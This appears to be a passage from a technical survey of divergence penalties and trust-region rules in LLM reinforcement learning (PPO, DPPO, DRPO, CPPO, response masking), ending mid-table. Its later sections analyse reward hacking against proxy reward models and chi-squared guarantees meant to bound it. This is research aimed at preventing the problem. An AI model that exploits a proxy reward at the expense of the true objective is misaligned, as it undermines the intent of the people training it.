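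The evidence from reward training is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems with β = 0.01. They compared GRPO without a penalty, GRPO with the usual per-token penalty in the loss, and their own method, which subtracts the cost-to-go of log-ratios after normalising the reward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

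| Model | Test | No penalty | Per-token loss | Cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | AIME 2025 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| 1.7 billion | OlympiadBench | 57.2 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| 4 billion | AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| 4 billion | OlympiadBench | 64.3 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | OlympiadBench | 66.3 | 62.9 | 77.7 |

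On the 30-billion-parameter model, the cost-to-go penalty came first on all six tests, and the per-token loss did worse than no penalty on all six. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the per-token loss beat the cost-to-go penalty on four tests, two of them by less than 0.3 points. On the smallest model, the cost-to-go penalty beat the per-token loss on four of the six tests.

The standard deviations in the paper come from resampling responses, so they do not cover differences between training runs. The usual per-token penalty is k3, which has a forward KL gradient, so the comparison both changes the direction of the KL and adds the later tokens. The paper has no run with a per-token k2 loss, which would separate the two effects.

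## Limits on each token's change and the drift of the whole response

Training algorithms penalise distance from the reference, and they also use token-level divergences to limit how far an update moves the policy π from the behaviour policy μ, which generated the samples. The samples become misleading as π moves away from μ.

The two policies differ when training reuses a batch or learns from older responses. They can differ even with identical weights, because the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients round numbers differently. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe mixture-of-experts models as the worst case. These models send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones, so a token's probability can be 0.9 in one program and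 0.001 in the other.

### From a product of ratios to a sum

Let ρₜ be π's probability of token t divided by μ's, given the same prefix sₜ, and let J(π) be the average reward of π. An exact correction turns an average over μ's responses into J(π):

J(π) = E_μ[ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T · R(y)]

where R(y) is the reward. This product is the whole-response weight whose variance grows exponentially with length, so training needs something less noisy. The following identity shows what can go:

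ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T − 1 = Σₜ (ρₜ − 1) · ρₜ₊₁ · … · ρ_T

Each term is the change at one token, multiplied by the ratios of all later tokens. Setting those later products to 1 gives the token-level surrogate:

L(π) = J(μ) + E_μ[R(y) · Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)]

Term t is the change in average reward if π samples token t and μ samples all the others. The surrogate adds up these single-token changes but leaves out interactions between them. At π = μ, its value and gradient equal those of J. In practice, implementations replace R(y) with an advantage A, the reward minus an average reward, to reduce noise.

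Suppose μ gives "yes" probability 0.5 at every token, π gives it 0.8, and the reward is 1 only if every token is "yes". With two tokens, J rises from 0.25 to 0.64, and the surrogate predicts 0.55. With ten tokens, J rises from 0.001 to 0.107, but the surrogate predicts only 0.007.

The surrogate uses prefixes sampled from μ, and token ratios do not reweight them, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives a two-token example. After a certain first token, both policies always write the same second token, so the second token's ratio is 1. Even if π almost never writes that first token any more, the ratio stays 1 and the second token keeps its full weight in training.

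### How large the error can be

The difference between L(π) and J(π) is

E_μ[R(y) · Σₜ (ρₜ − 1) · (1 − ρₜ₊₁ · … · ρ_T)]

Let d be the largest token-level total variation between μ and π at any prefix, and suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1. The average of |ρₜ − 1| under μ is twice the token-level total variation, so it is at most 2d. The average of the second factor's absolute value is twice the total variation between the two policies' continuations. By the upper bound from token sums, that is at most 2(T − t)d. Multiplying the two and adding over all positions gives

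|J(π) − L(π)| ≤ 2T(T − 1)d²

Pinsker's inequality turns this into T(T − 1)κ, where κ is the largest token-level KL(μ‖π).

Both forms of the bound grow with the square of the length. For 4,096 tokens and κ = 0.0001, Li and colleagues get a bound of 1,677 on the error in a reward that cannot exceed 1. They can lower it to 35 because the total variation between continuations cannot exceed 1 and, by the chain rule for KL, grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. Using the divergence of the whole response as well (a KL of 0.01 nats and a total variation of 0.05) lowers the bound to 4.1.

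The result is described as the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses, but the paper's own example undercuts this. If the whole-response total variation is 0.05, the average reward cannot change by more than 0.05. The guarantee would certify an improvement only if the surrogate predicted a gain of more than 4.1, about 80 times the largest possible change.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives a bound of four times the expected sum of token-level total variations along a response, which does not depend on the worst prefix. Token-level changes also add up in the gradient's error. For a single response, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the gap between the whole-response gradient and the surrogate's by a multiple of e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute values of log ρₜ. Over 300 tokens, e^D − 1 is about 19 if every log-ratio is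 0.01 and about 3.3 million if every one is 0.05.

These bounds give a reason to keep π near μ, but they are too loose to set a threshold, so in practice people choose thresholds by experiment.

### Clipping the ratio or the change in probability

PPO limits the ratio ρₜ of each sampled token. Its objective for a token is the smaller of ρₜA and the same product with ρₜ clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. With that value, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage contributes none once its ratio falls below 0.8. The gradient remains when it would move the ratio back toward 1.

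Total variation is half the average of |ρ − 1| under μ, so the clipping rule in effect applies a threshold to a one-sample estimate of that divergence. The estimate is poor for a large vocabulary. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 moves only 0.00099 of probability but gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping window. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, nearly 200 times as much, but gives a ratio of 0.81, which is still within the window.

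*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* introduced DPPO in February 2026. DPPO keeps PPO's one-sided rule but replaces the ratio test with a divergence test. It removes a token's gradient if the update would move the ratio further from 1 and the divergence between the two next-token distributions already exceeds a threshold δ. The simplest version merges all tokens except the sampled one into a single outcome, so the total variation is |π − μ| for the sampled token.

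Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) keeps PPO's boundary but replaces the cut-off with a quadratic penalty on the ratio:

ρA − (|A|/2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

The best ratio is 1 + ε for a positive advantage and 1 − ε for a negative one. In June 2026, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, showed that the penalty averages to a chi-squared divergence in which each token also has the weight |A|:

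Σ_v |A(v)| · (π(v) − μ(v))²/μ(v)

DRPO multiplies the penalty by μ(v), which cancels the denominator and leaves a weighted squared distance between the two distributions. The best probability for the sampled token is then μ + δ or μ − δ, which is DPPO's boundary.

The table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies a token's usual gradient, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.15. The first token has a positive advantage and the second a negative one, so both updates move the policy away from μ.

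| Rule | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 1 |
| SPO | −494 | 0.04 |
| DPPO | 1 | 0 |
| DRPO | 0.99 | −0.27 |

A negative factor pushes the token's probability back toward its value under μ, whereas PPO and DPPO only stop pushing it away. DRPO's factor cannot go below 1 − 1/δ, because a probability cannot change by more than 1, while SPO's has no lower limit.

### Training with the four rules

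*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* first tested DPPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should end near 100 per cent accuracy on such problems, and DPPO did. Training with token ratios and no limit collapsed, despite a very small learning rate. A PPO variant that measured its ratios against probabilities recomputed by the training software also collapsed, as did DPPO when it was switched to recomputed probabilities, so the limit has to refer to the probabilities that generated the text.

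A further test identified the updates that made training unstable. It started from the unlimited version and blocked only updates with a negative advantage on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, at most 0.5 per cent of the total, stabilised training, but a cut-off of 0.8 did not. In larger runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with PPO-style clipping and reached higher scores on the AIME.

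Yao, Zhou and colleagues compared all four rules, and the surrogate with no limit, in six settings with models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. Some settings used 8-bit arithmetic, which widens the gap between the generating and training software. DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the others in every setting. GRPO and SPO often collapsed at low precision, and DPPO was stable but often slower than DRPO. The surrogate with no limit did better here than in the DPPO paper. It was among the strong methods in some settings, but its accuracy dropped during training in three of the six, from 25 to 17 per cent in the worst case.

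The paper gives the threshold for SPO and DRPO in these runs as 12.5, but it is unclear whether this is δ. If it were, no change in probability could reach the boundary, and DRPO's factor would stay between 0.92 and 1.08. The value may instead be the coefficient 1/(2δ), which would make δ 0.04.

In the ablations, removing the weight |A|, which turns the penalty into a plain distance, made training less stable. Replacing the squared distance with a KL or total variation penalty lowered accuracy. Applying DRPO's correction only outside DPPO's boundary worked about as well as applying it everywhere, so the gain seems to come from pushing back tokens that have crossed the boundary. The authors conclude that the shape of the gradient matters more than which divergence appears in the objective.

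DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update leads away from μ. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, calculate the direction for the whole distribution. A small step that raises token k changes KL(μ‖π) in proportion to

(π(k) − μ(k)) + Σ_v π(v) · (μ(v) − π(v))

The ratio gives the sign of the first term but no information about the second. In 61 test batches, an average of 1,435 tokens per batch exceeded the limit, and the two criteria disagreed on only about 82 of them. Among the disputed tokens that each criterion kept, the divergence later grew for 36.9 per cent under the ratio and 34.2 per cent under the new criterion. This improvement is small, but the new masks gave better AIME scores than DPPO in all four training settings.

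### Whether token limits hold the response

Masking a token removes its contribution to the gradient, but its probability can still change because the other tokens' contributions update the same weights.

Even a limit that held exactly at every token would only weakly constrain the whole response. With δ = 0.15, the token-level total variations can sum to more than 1, the largest possible total variation, after seven tokens. Suppose μ gives "yes" probability 0.5 at every position and π gives it 0.65, which is just within the limit. Over 100 tokens, the total variation between the two policies' responses is about 0.87. Real updates change most positions far less than this, so when the total stays small, the token limit may seldom be the reason.

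Li and colleagues object to token masks on different grounds. Their bounds depend on the largest token-level divergence between the two policies at any prefix. Masking a token's gradient changes neither policy, so a violated bound stays violated. Later tokens also keep their gradients, even though their prefix contains the masked token.

PPO's clipping has an additional weakness. When a token has a negative advantage and a very large ratio, PPO keeps the unclipped gradient, on the reasoning that the update corrects an overshoot. If a routing flip caused the ratio, the result is a huge gradient in response to a rounding error. (Li and colleagues illustrate this with a ratio of 900, but they print the two probabilities the wrong way round, which would give 1/900.)

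Trust Region Masking drops a whole response if KL(μ‖π) at any token exceeds a threshold. A second version applies the threshold to the average over the response. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on mathematics problems and tested on the 2025 AIME. PPO clipping made training less stable than token ratios alone, while each mask kept it stable, with a threshold of 0.05 for the maximum and 0.001 for the average. Thresholds of 0.1 for the maximum and 0.002 for the average each failed alone but worked in combination.

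Dropping responses does not restore the guarantee either, because it also leaves the two policies unchanged, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The bound needs the token-level KL to be below the threshold at every prefix μ can reach, and in that case the mask removes nothing. If some prefix violates the limit, the bound fails with or without the mask, and the masked objective can be far from the full one even when the rejection rate is very low. They give two more modest reasons for masking. The rejection rate shows whether the assumption holds, and the rejected responses add most of the noise. They also prove a bound that doesn't need the assumption, but it subtracts the rejection rate and the whole-response total variation from the predicted gain.

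The maximum rule rejects long responses more often because they contain more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, the rule keeps 95 per cent of 500-token responses, 66 per cent of 4,096-token ones and 20 per cent of 16,000-token ones.

### A tighter limit early in the response

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) accepts token masks but argues against using the same threshold at every position. In the derivation of the error bound, a change at token t is multiplied by T − t, the number of tokens still to come. Early changes get more weight because they alter the prefix for every token after them. A uniform threshold also allows the same change whether or not the prefix has already drifted.

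CPPO limits both the divergence at each token and the divergence accumulated over the response. It multiplies the token-level total variation Dₜ by a weight wₜ that falls linearly from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, and compares the product with δ. With δ = 0.15, the limit on Dₜ rises from 0.15 to about 0.19. CPPO also caps the running total of the weighted divergences at δ plus δ_b times the total weight so far.

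For example, suppose δ = 0.15, δ_b = 0.015, and each of the first ten tokens has diverged by 0.02. Ignoring the small change in weights, the budget so far is 0.15 + 10 · 0.015 = 0.30, and the tokens have used 0.20, so the next token may diverge by at most 0.10. If each had diverged by 0.05, the total would exceed the budget, and CPPO would block every update leading away from μ until the average came down.

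Mao and colleagues prove that the budget lowers the error bound. With these settings, the bound is an eighth of the uniform one. For 8,000 tokens, it falls from 2.9 million to about 360,000, which is still too large to be informative for a reward between 0 and 1, so the case for CPPO rests on its experiments.

The experiments used four Qwen3 models, trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 for the largest model. The scores are the average percentage of correct answers on three years of the AIME, at each method's best checkpoint within a fixed number of steps.

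| Method | 1.7 billion, post-trained | 1.7 billion, base | 8 billion, base | 30 billion, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ratio clipping | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Whole-response mask, maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Whole-response mask, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO and DPPO used the same divergence and the same δ, so the gains of 1.9 to 5.6 points come from the weights and the budget. In ablations, the weights alone and the budget alone each beat DPPO, and randomly reassigning the position-dependent thresholds within a response lowered the score. For the base models, the budget δ_b varied by response. It was set from the 90th percentile of the response's own divergences, within a range of one to two times a minimum, so a response that had drifted more could get a larger budget.

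### Where the experiments disagree

Whole-response masks stabilised training for Li and colleagues, but they did no better than DPPO in three of the four columns above, and the maximum version did far worse than plain GRPO on the largest model. One likely reason is that this model wrote the longest responses. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, so changes in expert routing could have pushed single tokens past the threshold.

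The newest evidence, however, favours limiting the drift of the whole response. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains asynchronously on one response per prompt, often generated several updates earlier. For each token, it computes KL(μ‖π) over two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token. It averages these values over the response and drops the response if the average exceeds a threshold. With a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and a threshold of 0.001, training was stable for 2,160 steps. When the same measure and threshold were applied to single tokens, training collapsed by step 1,237, and accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 51.9 to 26.3 per cent.

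The test is weaker evidence against DPPO than it appears, because Hu and colleagues' token mask drops every token above the threshold, while DPPO keeps those whose updates would bring π back toward μ. The same threshold is also much stricter when applied to each token than to an average. A token with probability 0.50 reaches a KL of 0.001 when its probability moves to about 0.52, while DPPO would let it reach 0.65. Most tokens barely move, so the average can stay at 0.001 even if a few change a lot. In runs with the same model and a threshold of 0.003, the response-level rule rejected only 0.13 per cent of responses.

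A limit on the average drift per token lets the total drift grow with the length of the response, and the error bound depends on the total. An average of 0.001 nats over 4,096 tokens allows a total of about 4 nats. A response can also stay within the limit while probability moves among tokens that the sampler did not draw, because the two-outcome KL ignores those changes.

The gate's benefit appeared only in long runs. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy after about 4,000 updates was 30.8 per cent with the gate and 30.7 without it. After about 5,900 updates, it was 33.7 per cent with the gate and 30.6 without. Many comparisons of masking rules use much shorter runs.

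## What each penalty holds fixed

The policy that training would reach with exact arithmetic and unlimited samples also depends on whether the penalty is sequence-level or token-level. In a small example, each response is two tokens long, and each token is either a or b. The reference π0 gives each of the four responses probability 0.25. The reward is 1 for "aa" and 0 for the others, and β is 0.5.

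### One reward, six optimal policies

With reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. The factor is 7.39 for "aa" and 1 for the other three, so "aa" has probability 7.39/10.39 = 0.711.

Working backwards token by token gives the same answer. After an opening "a", a second "a" earns a reward of 1 and a "b" earns 0, so the best policy writes "a" with probability 7.39/8.39 = 0.881. The expected reward minus penalty from that prefix on is 0.5 · log(8.39/2) = 0.717. After an opening "b", no reward is available, so the best policy matches the reference and the value is 0. Applying the same formula to the first token, with values of 0.717 for "a" and 0 for "b", gives "a" probability 0.807. The probability of "aa" is therefore 0.807 · 0.881 = 0.711.

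A chi-squared penalty leads to different optimal policies at the two levels. Over whole responses, raising the probability of "aa" from 0.25 to p and lowering the others equally produces a chi-squared of (16/3)(p − 0.25)². The reward p minus half this penalty is largest at p = 0.4375. At the token level, giving "a" probability q produces a chi-squared of 4(q − 0.5)². Working backwards from the second token, the best q after an opening "a" is 0.75, which gives that prefix a value of 0.625. The best q for the first token is then 0.656, so this policy writes "aa" with probability 0.492.

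| Penalty | "a" first | "a" after "a" | "aa" | "ab" | "ba" and "bb", each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, whole response or token sum on policy prefixes | 0.807 | 0.881 | 0.711 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Forward KL, whole response or token sum on reference prefixes | 0.789 | 0.866 | 0.683 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Forward KL, token sum on policy prefixes | 0.755 | 0.809 | 0.611 | 0.144 | 0.123 |
| Chi-squared, whole response | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
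| Chi-squared, token sum on policy prefixes | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.164 | 0.172 |
| Chi-squared, token sum on reference prefixes | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.612 | 0.102 | 0.143 |

The rows are comparable only within one divergence, since the same β is a stronger penalty for chi-squared than for KL. (All six policies take account of the first token's effect on later penalties. A per-token loss that omits this effect would end at 0.752 for "aa" under reverse KL.)

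The last two columns show that a whole-response penalty preserves the reference odds between responses with equal rewards. Under a strictly convex generator, the optimal likelihood ratio of a response depends only on its reward, as in the derivation of f-DPO, so "ab", "ba" and "bb" stay equally likely. The token sums don't preserve these odds wherever they differ from the whole-response divergence. "ab" earns the same reward as "ba", but its probability changes because it shares its opening with the rewarded response. For chi-squared on policy prefixes, a larger β shrinks the gap between "ab" and "ba" but never closes it.

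### Why the backward solution needs the prefix ratio

The backward method worked for reverse KL because the best choice at a prefix did not depend on how the policy had reached it. For a general f-divergence it does. Suppose a finished response has ratio w = π/π0 and reward R. Averaged under the reference, it contributes w · R − β · f(w) to the objective. Let V(s, w) be the best average contribution from prefix s onwards, given that the prefix already has ratio w. Then

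V(s, w) = max Σ_v π0(v|s) · V(sv, w · r_v)

where sv is the prefix with token v added, and the maximum runs over next-token ratios r_v that average to 1 under the reference. The recursion starts from the finished responses and ends at the empty prefix with w = 1. In general, it has to carry a whole curve in w for every prefix, where the reverse KL method carried one number.

For reverse KL, V(s, w) = w · V(s, 1) − β · w log w. The second term does not depend on the next-token distribution, and the first is V(s, 1) scaled by w. The best next-token distribution is therefore the same for every w, so the recursion does not need to track w.

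For chi-squared, the best probability of a second "a" in the example is ½ + 1/(4w), where w is the policy's probability of the prefix divided by the reference model's. At w = 1 this is 0.75, the token-level answer. The whole-response optimum has w = 1.25 after the opening "a", which gives 0.70, and w = 2 would give 0.625. The reward from a prefix grows with w and the penalty on a further change grows with w², so the best change at the next token is smaller after a prefix that the policy has already made more common. A token-level chi-squared penalty on prefixes sampled from the policy sets w to 1 everywhere, as if each prefix were the start of a new response.

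Forward KL, KL(π0‖π), splits exactly into token terms, but the backward solution still needs w. The penalty weights each prefix by its probability under the reference, while the reward weights it by its probability under the policy, so w sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. After the opening "a" in the example, w is 1.58 and the best second-token probability is 0.866. With w = 1, it would be 0.809.

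### One large departure or many small ones

A whole-response penalty can be very different for two policies with the same sum of token-level penalties. If positions are independent, one plus the whole-response chi-squared equals the product over positions of one plus the token-level chi-squared. For a fixed sum of token-level values, that product is smallest when all of the deviation is at one token and grows as the deviation spreads out.

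| Token-level chi-squared | Token sum | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 at one token | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 at each of 10 tokens | 5 | 57 |
| 0.05 at each of 100 tokens | 5 | 131 |

The token sum penalizes all three equally. The whole-response penalty is 26 times as large for the last as for the first, because each departure increases the penalty on all the others. Once a policy has diverged by 0.05 at each of 100 tokens, a departure at another token adds about 131 times its token-level divergence to the whole-response penalty.

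At both the sequence level and the token level, reverse KL is the same whether a given total deviation is concentrated in one token or spread over many, so fixing the KL does not fix the chi-squared. For example, a policy might differ from the reference at only one position, where it always writes a token to which the reference gives probability 0.0067. Its KL is then 5 nats and its whole-response chi-squared is 147. If it instead deviates by 0.05 nats at each of 100 two-way choices that the reference makes with even odds, the KL is still 5 nats, but the chi-squared is about 12,000.

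For the same token sum, a whole-response squared Hellinger penalty is smaller when the change is spread over many tokens than when it is concentrated in a few. The reverse is true of a whole-response chi-squared penalty. For example, if the tokens' squared Hellinger distances sum to 0.9, the whole-response value is 0.9 when one token accounts for all of it and 0.6 when 100 tokens share it equally.

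*Sparse but Critical* found that reinforcement learning barely changes the model's next-token distribution at most positions, and that the share of such positions varies with the training method. Under DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions in the trained model's own responses. For a more tightly constrained model from the SimpleRL project, trained with GRPO, the figure was above 98 per cent. A model trained to imitate example answers had changed at many more positions, so not all training produces sparse change.

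The two reinforcement learning runs differ in more than their constraints, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of a limit. A more controlled comparison used two DAPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the upper clip on the token ratio. The run with the tighter clip of 0.2 left more positions unchanged than the run with 0.28, but its divergence was larger at the positions that changed most. A token-level limit can therefore concentrate the remaining deviation at fewer positions.

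Average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose modestly at the end. The paper links the early peak to choosing an approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding to stop. Individual responses varied widely and had isolated spikes throughout.

These measurements compare distributions after top-p truncation, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a set total probability. Truncation can hide small changes, because the divergence is exactly zero when both models' truncated distributions contain only the same single token, even if the full distributions differ. A check against estimates of the full distributions showed the same sparsity, so truncation does not seem to explain it.

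Sparse deviation is still far from the one-token case in the table. Suppose that 40 positions in a 4,000-token response each have a token-level chi-squared of 0.5, the others have zero, and the positions are independent. The token-level values sum to 20 and average 0.005 per token, but the whole-response chi-squared is about 11 million.

### Dividing by the length of the response

An average over tokens limits total drift much less than a sum does, and the limit weakens as responses get longer. Suppose training subtracts 5 times the average token-level reverse KL from each response's reward. In a 500-token response, each nat of total drift lowers the reward by 0.01. In an 8,000-token response, each nat lowers it by about 0.0006, so 160 nats of drift reduce the reward as much as 10 nats do in the shorter response. The policy can also lower this penalty by writing more text on which it agrees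 with the reference, without moving closer to the reference on the rest.

GRPO's objective, as Yao and colleagues write it out, looks like this penalty. For each response of T tokens it contains

(1/T) · Σₜ [ρₜ · A − β · Dₜ]

where A is the response's advantage, ρₜ is the token's ratio to the behaviour policy (here without clipping), and Dₜ is the sampled token penalty. When the policy has just generated the batch, every ρₜ is 1 and the value is A minus β times the average penalty. The gradient is a different matter, because the factor 1/T applies to the reward part too. Within one response, a nat of drift therefore costs the same relative to the reward at any length.

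Each token in an 8,000-token response counts a sixteenth as much as a token in a 500-token response. Because all prompts share the same model parameters, updates from short responses can move the policy away from the reference on long ones, where the penalty is a sixteenth as strong per token. Long wrong answers also persist more easily because the training signal against them is weaker at each token.

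Lambert's *Lecture 4* lists per-token and fixed-length averaging as alternatives to averaging within each response. Both give every token the same weight, regardless of response length. The same β can therefore have different effects in two programs that use the same divergence, and the difference is largest when response lengths vary most.

### A guarantee for the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) conclude in *Correlated Proxies* that a chi-squared penalty guarantees that a gain in an imperfect proxy reward is also a gain in the true reward, but only if the penalty is computed over the whole response.

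The assumption is that the proxy and the true reward have correlation c > 0 on the reference model's responses. This is a modest requirement for a learned reward, since the correlation is at least 0.9 if the reward model's mean squared error on those responses is at most 10 per cent of the true reward's variance. The two rewards can still differ by any amount on responses that the reference model almost never produces.

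Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the reference, and G̃ its gain in proxy reward. Each gain is in units of the corresponding reward's standard deviation under the reference. The theorem is

G ≥ (1/c) · [G̃ − √((1 − c²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared between the two policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits.

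To prove the theorem, we rescale the true and proxy rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and call them Z and Z̃. Under the reference, the difference Z̃ − cZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 − c². Its average under the policy is G̃ − cG, which equals the sum of (π − π0)(Z̃ − cZ) because its mean under the reference is 0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds that sum by the square root of the variance times the chi-squared, so G̃ − cG ≤ √((1 − c²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

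The theorem uses chi-squared because a limit on it, together with the reward's variance under the reference, bounds how far the mean reward can move. A KL limit gives no such guarantee. Suppose the reference writes some terrible response with probability 10⁻¹², and the policy writes it with probability 0.01. The reverse KL is only 0.22 nats. The response is so rare under the reference that its true reward can be a million standard deviations below average without pushing the variance above 1. With c = 0.9, the mean true reward could then fall by more than 4,000 standard deviations even though the proxy gives the response a nearly average score. Chi-squared is 10⁸ here, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. If the true reward has a known range, a limit on the total variation over whole responses gives a simpler guarantee.

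By the same inequality, G̃ cannot exceed √χ². The guaranteed gain is positive only if the policy achieves at least a fraction √(1 − c²) of this maximum, which is 44 per cent at c = 0.9 and 87 per cent at c = 0.5. When the proxy gain falls below this threshold, and there are enough different responses to choose from, some true reward with correlation c makes the policy worse than the reference.

### How far the guarantee reaches in a chat response

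For a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The prompt distribution is the same for both policies, so the occupancy chi-squared is the whole-response chi-squared averaged over prompts. Treating the response as one action fits the reward, which scores complete responses.

They also treat each token as an action and each prefix as a state, but for this view they prove only that the occupancy KL equals the sum of token-level KLs. The theorem still holds for chi-squared in this view, but the occupancy chi-squared is a weighted average of the chi-squared over the first token, the first two tokens, and so on, which includes products of ratios that a token sum leaves out. So neither view gives a guarantee for the sum of token-level chi-squared values.

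Because of the products, the theorem soon stops guaranteeing a gain in true reward as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution, and the policy is the optimal one under a reverse KL penalty. If the policy gains t standard deviations of proxy reward, the KL is t²/2 and the chi-squared is e^(t²) − 1. At c = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is positive only while t is below about 1.65, where the KL is 1.4 nats. At 10 nats, the proxy gain is 4.5 standard deviations, and the theorem allows the true reward to fall by up to about 10,700 standard deviations. With an exact chi-squared penalty, the guaranteed gain stays positive up to a proxy gain of about 2.3 standard deviations.

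This is a worst case, and real rewards are rarely so adversarial. If the true and proxy rewards were jointly normal, the true gain would be c · t at any distance. But the calculation shows that the guarantee does not cover policies at the distances common in RLHF, whichever penalty kept them there.

The theorem's objective also has a square root that ordinary penalties lack. It is the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − c²). In the two-token example, the reward and √χ² both grow in proportion to the extra probability on "aa", so the objective is linear in that probability and, for any positive correlation, is highest at a probability of 1. This is consistent with the guarantee, because "aa" is the only rewarded response and any true reward that correlates positively with the proxy must rate it above average. With the ordinary chi-squared penalty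 and β = 0.5, the objective is highest at a probability of 0.4375.

Huang and colleagues use a mixed chi-squared penalty that changes only one function in the DPO loss. They prove that their method competes with any policy whose responses the preference data cover well. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) objects that Laidlaw and colleagues optimise against one fixed proxy. It instead trains the policy to do well under the worst-case reward among all those with a given correlation, and reports better worst-case results in several environments.

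### What the language-model experiment trained on

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. A 70-million-parameter reward model served as the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, also compared the trained policies' answers with the reference policy's.

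| Penalty | True reward | Standard deviation across runs | Median win rate against the reference (%) | Range of win rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 | 52.8 | 52.0–54.0 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 | 51.5 | 11.9–53.8 |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Reference, untrained | 16.37 | 0 | – | – |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. Without one, the true reward fell by 7.2, while the two penalties differed by 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs. The stronger evidence for chi-squared is its consistency, since one of the five KL runs collapsed to a win rate of 12 per cent. The best coefficients were chosen by comparing true rewards, which someone training a real model could not do.

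The appendix gives the penalty as a term in the loss,

λ · (u + 1/u − 2)

where u is the policy's probability of the sampled response divided by the reference's. On paper, then, this is the whole-response penalty that the theorem requires, although without the square root. Its value is right on average over the policy's responses.

Differentiating the term gives (u − 1/u) · ∇log π(y|x). Averaged over responses from the current policy, this is half the gradient of chi-squared plus the gradient of forward KL, rather than the gradient of chi-squared alone. The KL row also uses the gradient of forward KL, because its loss is k3 on the whole response. The experiment therefore compares forward KL alone with forward KL plus half of chi-squared, and neither row uses the reverse KL that is standard in RLHF. When the policy is close to the reference, these penalties differ only in scale.

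Training code usually evaluates such formulas token by token, so the written definition alone does not show whether the program computed the penalty per token or over the whole response. The best coefficient, 0.0008, fits the whole-response reading better. With an advantage of 1, the push from the reward balances the penalty where u is about 1,250, or a total log-ratio of 7. That limit would meaningfully constrain a whole response. Applied to single tokens, it would let the policy make a token more than a thousand times as likely, which seems too weak a limit to have prevented the collapse.

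If the program computed the penalty token by token, the penalty was a sum of per-token terms over prefixes sampled from the policy. The theorem would not cover that sum, because it can be far below the chi-squared divergence over whole responses. If the program computed the penalty over whole responses, the theorem applies to the finished policy, but confirming a gain requires measuring the chi-squared divergence. Estimates from most batches are far too low, which makes the guarantee look better than it is.

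### Agents and tasks with many turns

An agent acts, sees the result and acts again, so the one-action view leaves out things that matter. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of penalty to differ once training extended to multi-turn conversations and tool use. Their evidence came from three simulated control tasks, in which they compared a penalty on the action distribution at each step with a penalty on the occupancy measure. The table gives median true reward, where higher (less negative) is better.

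| Penalty | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
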